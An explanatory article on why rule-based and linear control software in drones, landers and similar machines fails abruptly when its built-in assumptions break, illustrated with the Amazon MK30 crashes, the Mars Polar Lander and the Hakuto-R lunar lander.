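# Brittleness of rule-based and linear control software in autonomous systems

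## Controllers, rules and built-in assumptions

Control software turns measurements into commands for motors, engines, brakes or control surfaces (the hinged panels that steer an aircraft). It keeps drones level, holds cars in their lanes and lands spacecraft. Much of it uses fixed "if this, then that" rules or linear formulas, in which the command grows in proportion to the error. Both methods need little computation and are fairly easy to inspect. Both also rely on assumptions about the sensors, the machine or its surroundings, which may not be written down but must be true for the software to do its job. Software is brittle when it works well while its assumptions hold but fails abruptly after a small departure from them, and engineers can measure this brittleness.

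The controller is the software that computes the commands. The plant is the machine it controls, together with the physics that governs how the machine moves.

### The feedback loop

A small delivery drone with four propellers and a parcel under its body has to hold a height of 20 metres above a garden, then descend, land and switch off. Its sensors measure acceleration, rotation, air pressure and the distance to whatever is below. Each of these readings is noisy or indirect, so a program called an estimator combines them into a state estimate, the best available figures for height, speed and tilt. The controller compares the estimated height with the desired height (the setpoint) and computes a correction. The actuators, here the motors and propellers, turn the correction into force. The sensors then measure the resulting movement, and the cycle repeats.

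FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the online companion to a textbook on feedback, treats this loop of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control. The loop corrects an error without anyone having to know its cause. If a gust pushes the drone down or the battery weakens, the drone loses height, the error grows and the loop increases the thrust. But according to the same chapter, a badly designed loop can cause instability, and feedback also carries sensor noise into the machine's motion.

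PX4, a popular open-source autopilot, has the same parts under nearly the same names. Most of its motion-sensor drivers take 1,000 readings a second and publish results 250 times a second. PX4 also has a mixer between its controllers and the motors, which translates a demand such as "turn right" into a command for each motor. The mixer's arithmetic is specific to a type of vehicle, because it depends on where the motors sit relative to the centre of gravity and on how strongly the body resists rotation. A parcel that hangs off-centre shifts the centre of gravity, but the mixer keeps using the same arithmetic.

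The controller acts on a number in memory that represents the drone's height, not on the height itself. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, calls this stored representation the process model. A controller chooses its commands according to its process model, so a wrong figure there can produce a dangerous command even when every component is working properly.

### Rules and linear control laws

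To hold its height, the drone can use a linear control law: the command equals minus the gain times the error. In symbols,

u = −K · e

where e is the estimated height minus the desired height, u is the change in thrust, and the gain K sets how strongly the controller responds. Let K be 20 newtons per metre. If the drone hangs half a metre too low, e is −0.5 and the controller adds 10 newtons. At one metre too low it adds 20.

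If the drone carries a parcel one kilogram heavier than the program assumes, gravity pulls it down with an extra 9.8 newtons. The drone sinks until the control law adds that much thrust, 49 centimetres below the setpoint, but it still flies despite the false assumption about weight. Designers remove the remaining error with an integral term, which builds up for as long as any error persists. They often add a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. Together with the proportional term, these make a PID controller, one of the most common feedback controllers according to FBSwiki.

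Real autopilots use several such laws in sequence. In PX4's *Controller Diagrams*, a proportional law turns the height error into a desired climb rate, a PID law turns the error in climb rate into a desired acceleration, and further steps convert that acceleration into thrust and tilt. The software caps the climb rate and the thrust. An actuator is saturated when it is at its limit and cannot deliver what the controller commands, and a larger error then brings no larger response.

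A multiple of the height error cannot determine when the drone should switch off on landing, so the program also has a rule that stops the motors if the ground-contact signal is on. The rule has no intermediate output, so a false contact signal in flight cuts the thrust from enough to fly to zero, whereas an error of one centimetre in the height estimate changes the thrust by a fifth of a newton under the linear law above.

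Developers know that a rule for detecting landing can fail, so they add checks to it. PX4's *Land Detector Configuration* describes three stages (ground contact, maybe landed, landed), each with tighter conditions than the last. The conditions must hold for 300 milliseconds before the drone enters the next stage. Ground contact requires low thrust and no vertical or horizontal movement. If the drone has a distance sensor, the ground must also be less than one metre away. At "maybe landed", a drone under position or velocity control sets its thrust to zero.

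The checks also rely on assumptions. "Low" thrust means low compared with the hover throttle, the setting at which the drone neither climbs nor sinks. Somebody enters this number, and its default is 50 per cent. With a minimum throttle of 10 per cent, the basic formula puts the threshold for ground contact at 10 + 0.3 × (50 − 10) = 22 per cent. A lighter drone that hovers at 35 per cent should have a threshold of 17.5 per cent. With the default setting, it passes the thrust test in mid-air if its thrust dips to 20 per cent on the way down. PX4's developers warn that a wrong hover setting can trigger ground-contact or maybe-landed detection during a descent, which makes the motors drop and surge back (a "twitch"). Missing equipment weakens the checks too, because a condition that the drone has no sensor to test counts as true.

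Most autonomous machines combine rules with linear control laws, and the rules switch the laws on and off. In the PX4 autopilot, the position control law runs only while the drone is holding its position or the requested velocity along an axis is zero, and the landing rule can override it. The same code, with different settings and modules, also controls PX4's rovers, boats and submarines.

### Specification, assumptions and requirement

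Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system must achieve, has a compact way of stating the role of assumptions. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, meaning the computer with its program, from the environment, the part of the world with which the machine interacts. They meet only in events and states that belong to both, such as a sensor signal or a command to a motor. A requirement R is a condition on the environment: the lift comes to the floor where somebody pressed the button. A specification S is a condition on the shared signals alone, so that a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about lifts. The environment assumptions E bridge the gap. The relation among them is

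E, S ⊢ R

or in words: R follows from E and S together, with no further knowledge of the environment.

Jackson's lift example shows how much physics E can contain. The program switches the motor off when a sensor detects the rising car 8.25 inches below the floor. Without power, the car coasts upward another 8 inches and stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brake wears until the car coasts 12 inches, the same program, with no fault in it, stops the car 3.75 inches above the floor.

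For the landing drone, the three statements might run as follows:

- R: the motors stop once the drone is standing on the ground, and never before.
- S: when the contact signal has been on for 300 milliseconds, cut the motors; otherwise keep them running.
- E: the contact signal stays on for 300 milliseconds when the drone is standing on the ground, and at no other time.

Suppose the signal comes from a switch in the landing legs. At 20 metres, a gust swings the parcel against one leg and holds the switch closed for half a second. The program cuts the motors, as S prescribes, and the drone falls. A tester could compare the code with its specification line by line and find nothing wrong. False landing signals caused real delivery drones to crash in 2024.

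The entailment remains valid when E is false, but it no longer guarantees R, which may then hold or fail by luck. If the parcel had struck the switch two centimetres above the lawn, the drone would have dropped gently onto the grass and nobody would have learned that the assumption was wrong.

*Design for Robustness* (2024), a set of lecture slides from Carnegie Mellon University, lists what can break the argument that a system meets its requirements: a missing or incorrect specification, assumption or requirement, or a bug that violates the specification. Testing a program against its specification finds the bugs, but Leveson holds that most losses involving software come from wrong or incomplete assumptions and from conditions the software does not handle. The support cited for "most" is a 1992 study and Leveson's own 2012 book, so the proportion is uncertain for current systems, though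 there is no doubt that losses can happen this way. Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson in the 1990s, says that for requirements, "the environment is not the most important thing--it is the only thing."

Kang's *The Role of Environmental Deviations in Engineering Robust Systems* (2021) extended the notation to changing environments. If the environment changes from E to E′, S may no longer secure R, and the engineer must find a revised S′ that secures R under both. Every safeguard adds cost and complexity, and no practical system will withstand all possible deviations, so Kang wants designers and their clients to decide openly which ones the system must withstand.

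### Four kinds of assumption

"Environment" has a broader meaning in this framework than in everyday use. For an aircraft's electronics, Jackson includes the pilot, the airframe, the engines, the atmosphere and the runway. For machines that move, dividing the environment into four kinds is more useful, because different people can check each kind.

| Kind | Drone example | How it can turn out false |
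|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The leg switch closes only under the weight of the drone | The parcel swings against the leg in flight |
| Plant | The drone hovers at 50 per cent throttle | The drone releases its parcel and now hovers at 35 per cent |
| Surroundings | The landing spot is firm and level | Snow hides a slope, and the drone tips over as it settles |
| People and operations | Customers keep away until the motors stop | A customer pulls at the parcel, and the height law adds thrust against the pull |

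The kinds sometimes overlap. If a technician copies the hover setting from a different model of drone, the resulting false statement is about the plant, but it comes from human error.

Lewis, Mahatham and Wrage (2004), in *Assumptions Management in Software Development*, had earlier sorted assumptions into five types: control (the order in which parts of a program run), environment, data, usage and convention. They illustrated the types with a database tool written in Java, and the scheme suits office software better than a physical machine driven by propellers. Their account of why assumptions go unrecorded applies to both. Developers make assumptions when a requirement is vague or a fact is missing and they have to keep coding. They seldom record these assumptions, and the people who know enough to judge them rarely see them. While building a tool for recording assumptions, Lewis and colleagues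 recorded their own and rejected one on review. A programmer had assumed that an assumption's type and description would together always form a unique label, but programmers copy and paste, so two entries could easily be identical.

Many assumptions in control software take the form of numbers. A hover throttle of 50 per cent, for example, is correct only while the drone weighs what it did in the workshop. Other assumptions come from the mathematics. PX4's developers state in their documentation that their formula for adjusting a fixed-wing aircraft's commands to its airspeed treats the mixer and the servos, the small motors that move the control surfaces, as linear. An assumption that holds throughout testing attracts no attention, and the person who could have questioned it may be a mechanic or a courier who knows the field but never reads the code. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*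 (2025), a survey of the research literature, reports that checking requirements depends heavily on this kind of knowledge.

More diligence would reduce the number of unwritten assumptions but never eliminate them. As Jackson points out, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. The assumption that the leg switch shows whether the drone has landed can fail because of a swinging parcel, ice in the mechanism, a short circuit, a dog jumping at a low-flying drone, or something nobody has thought of.

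### What autonomy adds

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) defines an autonomous operation as one in which a drone flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, distinguishes this from automatic flight, in which the drone follows programmed instructions and the pilot can still intervene. A programmed emergency procedure, such as returning home after the radio link fails, does not make a flight autonomous.

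In *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?*, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. Brittleness matters most for drones that run on fixed rules with no pilot able to intervene, because they meet the legal definition of autonomy but lack the ability EASA describes.

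For automatic drones, EASA calls it essential that the remote pilot take control in events the drone isn't programmed to handle. The system's built-in assumptions then include a person who will notice when something unexpected happens and take over. That person can compensate when any of the many unwritten assumptions turns out to be false. Without the pilot, all of those assumptions have to be true.

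Even with a working radio link, a pilot has very little time to correct a false landing signal. If the motors shut off at 20 metres, the drone hits the ground in about two seconds, at roughly 70 kilometres an hour. In that time the pilot would have to see the fall, work out that the signal was false and restart the motors with enough height left to stop the descent. Anyone standing in the garden could see that the drone had not landed, but they would have no way to control it.

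## What brittleness means and how it can be measured

A person watching a delivery drone from a garden knows things about parcels, gusts and landings that nobody wrote into the drone's program. In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers called programs with such gaps "brittle". They were writing about expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge, often as if-then rules.

### Expert systems and the qualification problem

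McCarthy (1984) called expert systems "brittle" in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits. One example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Used as intended, it did about as well as experts. But if a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before that. When a user typed in a bacterium missing from its database, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", which at least showed the doctor that the program had no advice to give.

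In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) used "brittleness" to mean the trouble programs have with problems their builders did not foresee. People facing such problems fall back on more general knowledge, so Lenat and colleagues planned to spend a decade building a huge store of common sense for programs to draw on. John Holland's "Escaping Brittleness" (1986) instead proposed programs that learn by strengthening or weakening their rules according to results and generating new ones.

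Writing more exceptions by hand does not solve the problem, because no list of exceptions to a rule about the world is ever complete. This is called the qualification problem. For example, a rule for crossing a river by rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. The boat must also not leak or be chained to the bank, and a reader can always add another condition. Jackson made the same point about environment assumptions. A controller's safety therefore depends partly on what it does in the cases its list omits.

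### A definition

A controller is brittle, for a given requirement and a given environment, if all of the following are true:

- It meets the requirement while its assumptions hold.
- A small departure from those assumptions, of a kind that can really occur, makes it violate the requirement.
- The violation is abrupt: the harm is out of proportion to the departure.

Calling a disturbance "small" requires a way to measure it. A change in a parcel's weight can be measured in kilograms, and a switch fault by the number of wrong readings. Engineers have to choose the measure, and their choice affects which controllers count as brittle.

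A coding bug is a mismatch between a program and its specification, and it can cause harm even when every assumption is true. Brittle code can match its specification exactly, as the drone's landing rule did when the parcel pressed the switch. Some cases involve both a bug and brittleness. *Robustness Assurance for Systems at Scale* (Goodenough, 2011) describes a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of events) that appeared only when call requests arrived in quick succession during a status update. It also describes an assumption that a new failure would not quickly follow an automatic recovery.

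Random hardware failure has a physical cause, such as a worn bearing or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. A spare part often helps, because two parts seldom break at the same time. But a spare computer running the same brittle program on the same readings will issue the same wrong command.

Low accuracy is also different from brittleness. An altimeter that always reads 30 centimetres too high makes the drone fly 30 centimetres too low on every flight, an error you can detect with a tape measure.

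An unreliable drone sometimes fails in the conditions it was designed for, so its makers can estimate the failure rate by flying it. A brittle drone may never fail in those conditions and still fail when they change. If 10,000 independent flights pass without a false landing signal, the rate of false signals is below about 3 in 10,000 flights with 95 per cent confidence, but only under the same conditions. The estimate no longer applies once the operator introduces a longer parcel that can reach the leg switch.

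### Abrupt failure and graceful degradation

A graph of performance against the size of the departure shows the difference most clearly. The table gives points on two such curves for the delivery drone. One is for the linear height law without an integral term, when the parcel is heavier than the program assumes. The other is for the landing rule, when a false contact signal occurs at 20 metres.

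| Extra weight | Height lost under the linear law | Length of false signal | Height lost under the landing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 12 cm | 100 ms | none |
| 0.5 kg | 25 cm | 200 ms | none |
| 0.75 kg | 37 cm | 299 ms | none |
| 1 kg | 49 cm | 300 ms | 20 m |

The linear law's performance declines gradually as the departure grows, so an operator can notice the sag and land. The landing rule performs perfectly for short false signals, so it gives no warning before it fails abruptly on longer ones. The linear law also fails abruptly at the weight where the motors saturate, and engineers use stability margins to describe another of its limits.

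*A theory of robust software synthesis* (2011) extended the idea of graceful behaviour from control theory to automata, which are models that move between separate states.

The aim of *A theory of robust software synthesis* (2011) was to let designers guarantee a limit on how far performance can fall under disturbances of limited strength. *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems* requires that a small disturbance cause only a small deviation, and that the effect of a one-off disturbance disappear after finitely many steps. The height law meets both conditions within its thrust limits, since the drone climbs back when somebody removes the extra weight. The landing rule meets neither, because one extra millisecond makes the drone lose 20 metres of height, and the drone stays on the ground after the false signal ends.

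A system can also degrade gracefully by giving up its less important goals. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) argues that partial failure is certain, and that the more robust system keeps the most guarantees in any environment. If a drone's contact signal is doubtful, the drone could drop the guarantee that it switches off promptly and keep the guarantee that its motors never stop in flight. The client, the manufacturer or the law has to rank the guarantees, because their importance can't be determined by logic alone.

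### Robustness as a set of tolerated deviations

Kang wants designers to decide which deviations a system must withstand, and that requires a way to work out which ones it withstands already. Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020), in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*, provide one. They describe the environment E as a set of event sequences. A deviation is a sequence that E does not contain. The robustness of a machine M for a property P, written

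Δ(M, E, P)

is the largest set of deviations under which M still guarantees P. Their tool first finds every environmental behaviour that is safe for the machine, then subtracts the normal ones. Zhang and colleagues offer the result as a possible definition of a program's operating envelope.

A small version of the landing rule can be worked out by hand. Suppose the program reads the leg switch three times, recording 1 for contact and 0 for no contact. In the air, the normal sequence is 000, and the other seven possible sequences are deviations. The property is that the motors keep running. On the ground, the normal sequence is 111, the other seven are deviations, and the property is that the motors are off after the third reading.

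| The program cuts the motors after | Deviations tolerated in the air | Deviations tolerated on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| One contact reading | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Two in a row | 4 of 7 (100, 010, 001, 101) | 2 of 7 (110, 011) |
| Three in a row | 6 of 7 (all except 111) | 0 of 7 |

All three designs pass a test in the normal environment, but they differ greatly in what they tolerate. In the air, each design tolerates everything that the one above it does and more, so the ranking does not depend on how likely each deviation is. But the counts do not measure risk. A parcel that leans on the switch produces 111, the only sequence that makes the most tolerant design fail, and this may be the most common deviation.

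Measured brittleness also depends on the property being checked. Zhang and colleagues expected a naive network protocol, written for a perfect channel, to tolerate no deviations. Using their tool, they found that it tolerated corrupted bits, because the property required only that inputs and outputs alternate, not that the message be correct.

The 2020 measure covers only requirements that something bad never happens. A drone that never cuts its motors satisfies the requirement for the air and violates only the deadline on the ground. *Non-Blocking Robustness Analysis in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) tests progress towards a goal by removing possible steps from the model and checking whether the system can still reach its goal from every state. *Omega-Regular Robustness* (2025) derives a ranking of behaviours from the requirement itself, without a separate model of faults. For systems with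 chance events, *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) checks whether a property still holds when every probability may shift by up to a set amount. With a shift of 0.05, a probability of 0.5 can become anything from 0.45 to 0.55.

The number of deviations grows very quickly. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) models a machine that feeds a buffer with room for one part. Even this system has 2<sup>101</sup> possible sets of deviations, most of them physically impossible. Shih and colleagues asked language models to pick out the realistic deviations, then checked those exhaustively. GPT-5.2 proposed 18, of which 16 were feasible, and the control program tolerated 15 of the 18. It did not tolerate a failed unloading, in which the part stays in the buffer, the program lets in another, and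 the buffer overflows. The guarantee covers only the listed deviations, so the qualification problem returns if the language model leaves one out.

Physical quantities such as weight and wind vary continuously, so no one can test every value. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, use simulation to search for small deviations that cause the system to violate its requirement. They tested learned controllers, but the question of whether small deviations cause violations applies equally to fixed ones. A violation close to normal conditions is evidence of brittleness, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

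### Tuning for expected disturbances

Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that tuning a system for the disturbances its designers expect makes it fragile to others. Their model is a forest on a 32-by-32 grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. When a spark hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree afterwards. In a randomly planted forest, the yield collapses above a critical density. A planner who leaves some squares empty as firebreaks can keep the yield above 0.9.

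The argument assumes that the planner maximises the average yield, knows how likely a spark is at each spot, and has to give up trees for every firebreak. The best layout then has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. For a continuous version of the model in two dimensions, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived that the area between firebreaks is exactly proportional to the probability of a spark raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are a thousand times rarer, the patches are a hundred times larger, so if the pattern of sparks changes and one lands there, the fire burns a hundred times as much forest. One tree planted by mistake in a firebreak also lets the fire through.

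Newman and colleagues object that few planners care only about the average. They made the planner averse to large losses, which eliminated fires that destroy the whole forest. On a 128-by-128 grid, the yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with a stronger aversion. They conjecture that such layouts are also less sensitive to flawed firebreaks and changed spark patterns. Carlson and Doyle themselves mention accepting less than the peak yield as a common engineering strategy.

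Other criticisms concern the statistics of fire sizes and do not refute the claim about fragility. The model predicts a power law, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size, but Newman and colleagues calculate an exponent of −3/2 for the cumulative distribution, while the measured exponent for real forest fires is −1/2. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a generalised version of the theory has to assume some power laws to derive another.

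But for control software the support is mostly analogy, and Carlson and Doyle say that their model does not realistically represent any specific system. The effect could arise in the landing rule if a designer who expects only brief false contacts requires three readings in a row, because the drone would then be unable to tolerate a lost reading on the ground. Adding a good distance sensor might improve both columns of the table, so tuning does not necessarily create fragility.

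### Is the word empty, and can software fail?

All software relies on assumptions, but not all software is brittle, so the term is still meaningful. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with models of two radiation therapy machines, the Therac-20 and its successor, the Therac-25, which gave several patients fatal overdoses. The requirement was that an X-ray beam fires only when a part called the flattener is in place. Both models met this requirement when the nurse followed the normal steps.

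Meira-Góes and colleagues then added deviations. If the nurse chose the electron beam, went back, switched to X-rays and fired quickly, the Therac-25 could fire before the flattener had moved into place. Hardware interlocks on the Therac-20 prevented this. Both machines relied on assumptions, but the Therac-25 was strictly less robust. When the researchers changed its software model to block the keyboard until the flattener was in position, it became as robust as the Therac-20. Calling a system "brittle" means little without naming the requirement and the deviations.

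Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* raises a different objection, that software can contain design errors but cannot fail. It defines a failure as an event in which a working part stops working, as when a fan blade snaps, and argues that software does not wear out and always follows its instructions. The article applies this argument to well-known accidents, including those involving the Therac-25 and the first Ariane 5 rocket.

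Brittleness is a lasting property of a design rather than an event, and the distinction matters when estimating risk. A database and its backup could both fail because the same faulty command fills both disks. If each has a 20 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail may therefore be higher than the 4 per cent found by multiplying 0.2 by 0.2.

Entropic Thoughts goes too far, however, in claiming that every such error is present in the design from the first minute of deployment. A hover setting of 50 per cent can be correct on the first flight and wrong after the operator fits lighter batteries. The code is unchanged and no part has broken, but the setting assumes a weight the drone no longer has. The drone can then fail to do its job even though its software runs exactly as written.

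## How rules fail: false signals, rejected measurements and missing cases

A program applies its rules to the values in its memory, whether or not those values match the world. Rules go wrong in four main ways:

- A signal that the program can measure stands in for the fact that matters, and the two come apart.
- The program stores a momentary signal and acts on it later, when it is no longer true.
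- A plausibility filter, which discards readings that look impossible, discards true ones because they disagree with the program's estimate.
- A situation arises for which the program has no rule.

### A signal stands in for the fact

A drone's control program infers that the drone has landed from a proxy, such as a closed switch, low thrust or a short distance to the ground, because no sensor measures landing directly. The proxy works as long as only a landing produces that reading.

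On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones each cut power to its six propellers while coming in to land at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was at 217 feet (66 metres) and the second, four minutes later, was at 183 feet (56 metres). Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes less than four seconds and ends at about 130 kilometres an hour.

Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation. Each drone estimated its altitude with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. A recent software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. While the drones were flying in light rain, the lidar gave faulty readings, the software registered a landing, and a shutdown rule stopped the propellers.

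Accounts differ on whether rain was involved. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The NTSB's probable cause for one of the drones, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, doesn't mention rain and attributes the loss of engine power to "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update." The cause of the sensor error is therefore uncertain, but the accounts agree that the altitude reading was wrong and that the motors stopped because of it.

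Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two additional landing sensors called squat switches, metal prongs under the body that pushed in on contact with the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing when two of its three sensors agreed. Both switches are open in the air, so a false lidar reading alone would not have been enough to confirm a landing. It is unclear why Amazon left the switches off the MK30. One possible reason is that the MK27 was designed to land in customers' gardens, whereas the MK30 drops its parcels from about 13 feet. Another is that engineers often remove parts to save weight and cost.

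Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. Kudrna also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now used several sensor inputs, so one errant lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. Switches have faults too, as when a parcel swings against a drone's leg. But if the source described the MK27's logic correctly, a lidar error alone could not have stopped its motors in the air.

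Dust, like rain, can come between a lidar and the ground. After flying its drones in the Arizona desert, Amazon found that dust could interfere with their altitude readings in what it called "extremely rare cases". FLYING reports that the company gave dust as the reason for pausing its drone deliveries in January 2025.

### A momentary signal takes effect later

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and sent no further signals. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to investigate. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause.

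Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown when any one gave two positive readings in a row. It did not wait for a second leg, because the engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact or the lander might tip over.

The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In tests, this movement usually produced a false contact signal that lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average. A signal must last at least 10 milliseconds to cover two readings, and it always covers two if it lasts 20 milliseconds or more. Between those durations, the result depends on when the readings fall. For example, a 12-millisecond signal covers two readings only if the first reading falls within the signal's first 2 milliseconds,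 which happens one time in five.

After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander, built for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. The false signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the second. Each test produced at least one signal long enough that the software was certain to accept it.

The probable sequence on Mars was as follows:

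1. At about 1,500 metres, a false signal covers two readings. The program sets a stored value, the indicator state, to "true".
2. The signal ends and the sensor correctly reads "no contact". No line of code sets the indicator state back to "false".
3. About a minute later, the radar measures an altitude of 40 metres. The program checks whether any sensor is stuck by looking at its two latest readings. Neither shows contact, so the program marks the sensor as good.
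4. The program enables engine shutdown. The indicator state is "true" and the sensor is marked as good, so the engines stop.

At 40 metres the lander was sinking at about 13 metres per second. With Martian gravity at 3.7 metres per second squared and no thrust, its speed on impact would have been

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

or about nine times the planned 2.4. The 2001 project corrected the code with one added line, which resets the indicator state before each new pair of readings.

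The mission's system requirements prohibited any use of the touchdown data above 12 metres, a limit the project later raised to 40. But whoever copied the requirements into the software specification left out this safeguard. They kept a neighbouring sentence requiring the software to start reading the sensors early to keep the processor's workload constant. In Jackson's terms, the specification no longer secured the requirement, and tests against the specification could not reveal the omission.

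Other tests nearly exposed the fault. A trial of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signal, but the engineers who reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later did not consider it, and the specialist responsible for the sensor was absent. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the landing software running, but the software received no signal from the sensors because an error in a wiring drawing had left them wrongly connected. Technicians discovered this when they pushed up on the footpads and no touchdown registered. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and touchdown registered, but they did not repeat the unfolding test. In another test the software correctly ignored a sensor that was stuck on, which gave the engineers confidence in its fault handling, although a brief false signal was still dangerous.

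Before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures. Lockheed Martin's description of the software and its testing satisfied them. An engineer testing the 2001 lander discovered the fault by accident when he or she pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and saw the engines shut down anyway.

The cause is probable but not proved, because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL's board had "little doubt" about it but rated six other failures as plausible, including rough ground, a shifted centre of mass and a parachute draped over the lander. A separate panel named the same most probable cause in *mpiat summary*, though it relied on the same investigation. The tests give strong evidence that the software would have stopped the engines if the lander reached 40 metres in working order, but they can't show whether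 it did.

### A filter rejects true measurements

A program can guard against false signals by comparing each reading with a predicted value. The estimator predicts the next altitude from the last one and the speed of descent. If the sensor's reading is too far from the prediction, the filter discards the reading and the program continues with the prediction alone.

The Japanese company ispace used such a filter on its Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander, which attempted to land on the Moon in April 2023. According to the analysis ispace published a month later, the lander crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater, and the measured altitude correctly rose sharply as the ground dropped away. The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and rejected the altimeter's readings from then on.

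To see why the filter never recovered, suppose a lander sinks at 50 metres per second, measures its altitude once a second, and discards any reading more than 500 metres from the predicted altitude. The figures in this example are invented, except for the height of the cliff.

| Time | Measured altitude (correct) | Predicted altitude | Difference | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s, before the cliff | 6,000 m | 6,000 m | 0 m | accepts |
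| 1 s, past the cliff | 8,950 m | 5,950 m | 3,000 m | rejects |
| 2 s | 8,900 m | 5,900 m | 3,000 m | rejects |
| 120 s | 3,000 m | 0 m | 3,000 m | rejects |

The filter accepts only readings close to its prediction, and only accepted readings can correct that prediction. After one large prediction error, the filter can therefore reject every later reading, however accurate.

On the real lander, the estimated altitude reached zero when the true altitude was about 5 kilometres. The lander kept descending slowly, as it would just before touchdown, until its fuel ran out and it fell. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 kilometres ends at roughly 125 metres per second. The cliff accounts for only about 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error. Part of the rest may have come from small errors in the estimated speed, which accumulate when no measurement corrects them.

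The filter was still a reasonable precaution. Suppose the estimator in the example moves halfway towards each reading it accepts. At a true altitude of 6,000 metres, a single false reading of 1,000 would lower the estimate to 3,500, and the lander would start braking too early. Such readings are a realistic danger. JPL's board considered whether the Mars lander's radar could have detected the discarded heat shield and registered it as the ground, but found no evidence for this.

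The Mars lander's software could also have failed by rejecting radar measurements. It compared the speed measured by radar with a speed calculated from the lander's motion since before it entered the atmosphere. Certain mismatches would have made the lander attempt to land without radar, which it was extremely unlikely to survive. The board thought this improbable because the motion sensors would have had to perform far outside their specification.

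A better filter would also compare the readings with one another. In the example, the rejected readings fall by 50 metres every second, which matches the lander's rate of descent. A loose connection would probably produce scattered readings. A filter that started accepting readings again after ten consistent ones would have recovered about ten seconds after the cliff. It would have worked less well if the radar had locked onto a falling heat shield, because those readings can also change smoothly.

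A terrain map would have helped more, because the estimator could have used it to account for the cliff. But ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route.

### No rule fits the situation

Because of the qualification problem, a list of rules always leaves out some situations. A missing situation can be hard to notice even when the list has a rule for a nearly identical one.

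While investigating the Mars lander, the JPL board's software reviewers found a second fault, unrelated to the engines. The lander had a spare radio receiver. If no command from Earth arrived for a set time, the software was supposed to treat the main receiver as failed and switch to the spare. But after touchdown, the program first checked whether any command had arrived since the landing. If none had, it skipped the rest of the procedure, including the switch.

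This worked if the receiver broke down after a few days on the surface, but a receiver that failed during the descent would never deliver the first command, so the software would never replace it. The tests couldn't reveal the problem because the engineers sent commands after the simulated landing in every test. A second error had the same effect. The 24-hour wait restarted whenever the lander woke, and the lander never stayed awake that long.

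A stored sequence gave the mission a partial remedy. It would start a few days after landing if no new orders came, and would switch receivers at a fixed time. It didn't have to diagnose anything, so it could cover failures that nobody had listed. The descent had fewer safeguards of this kind. Most phases had only one trigger for starting the next, and the descent sequence could not continue without it. JPL's board cited the lack of a second, independent trigger for each phase as a design weakness.

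Designers can also write a catch-all rule for events they have not foreseen. When Amazon's MK30 delivery drone encounters unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, it switches to vertical flight, scans its surroundings for a clear spot and lands. In November 2025 a drone in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable after a delivery and landed this way, with damage to its propellers but no reported injuries.

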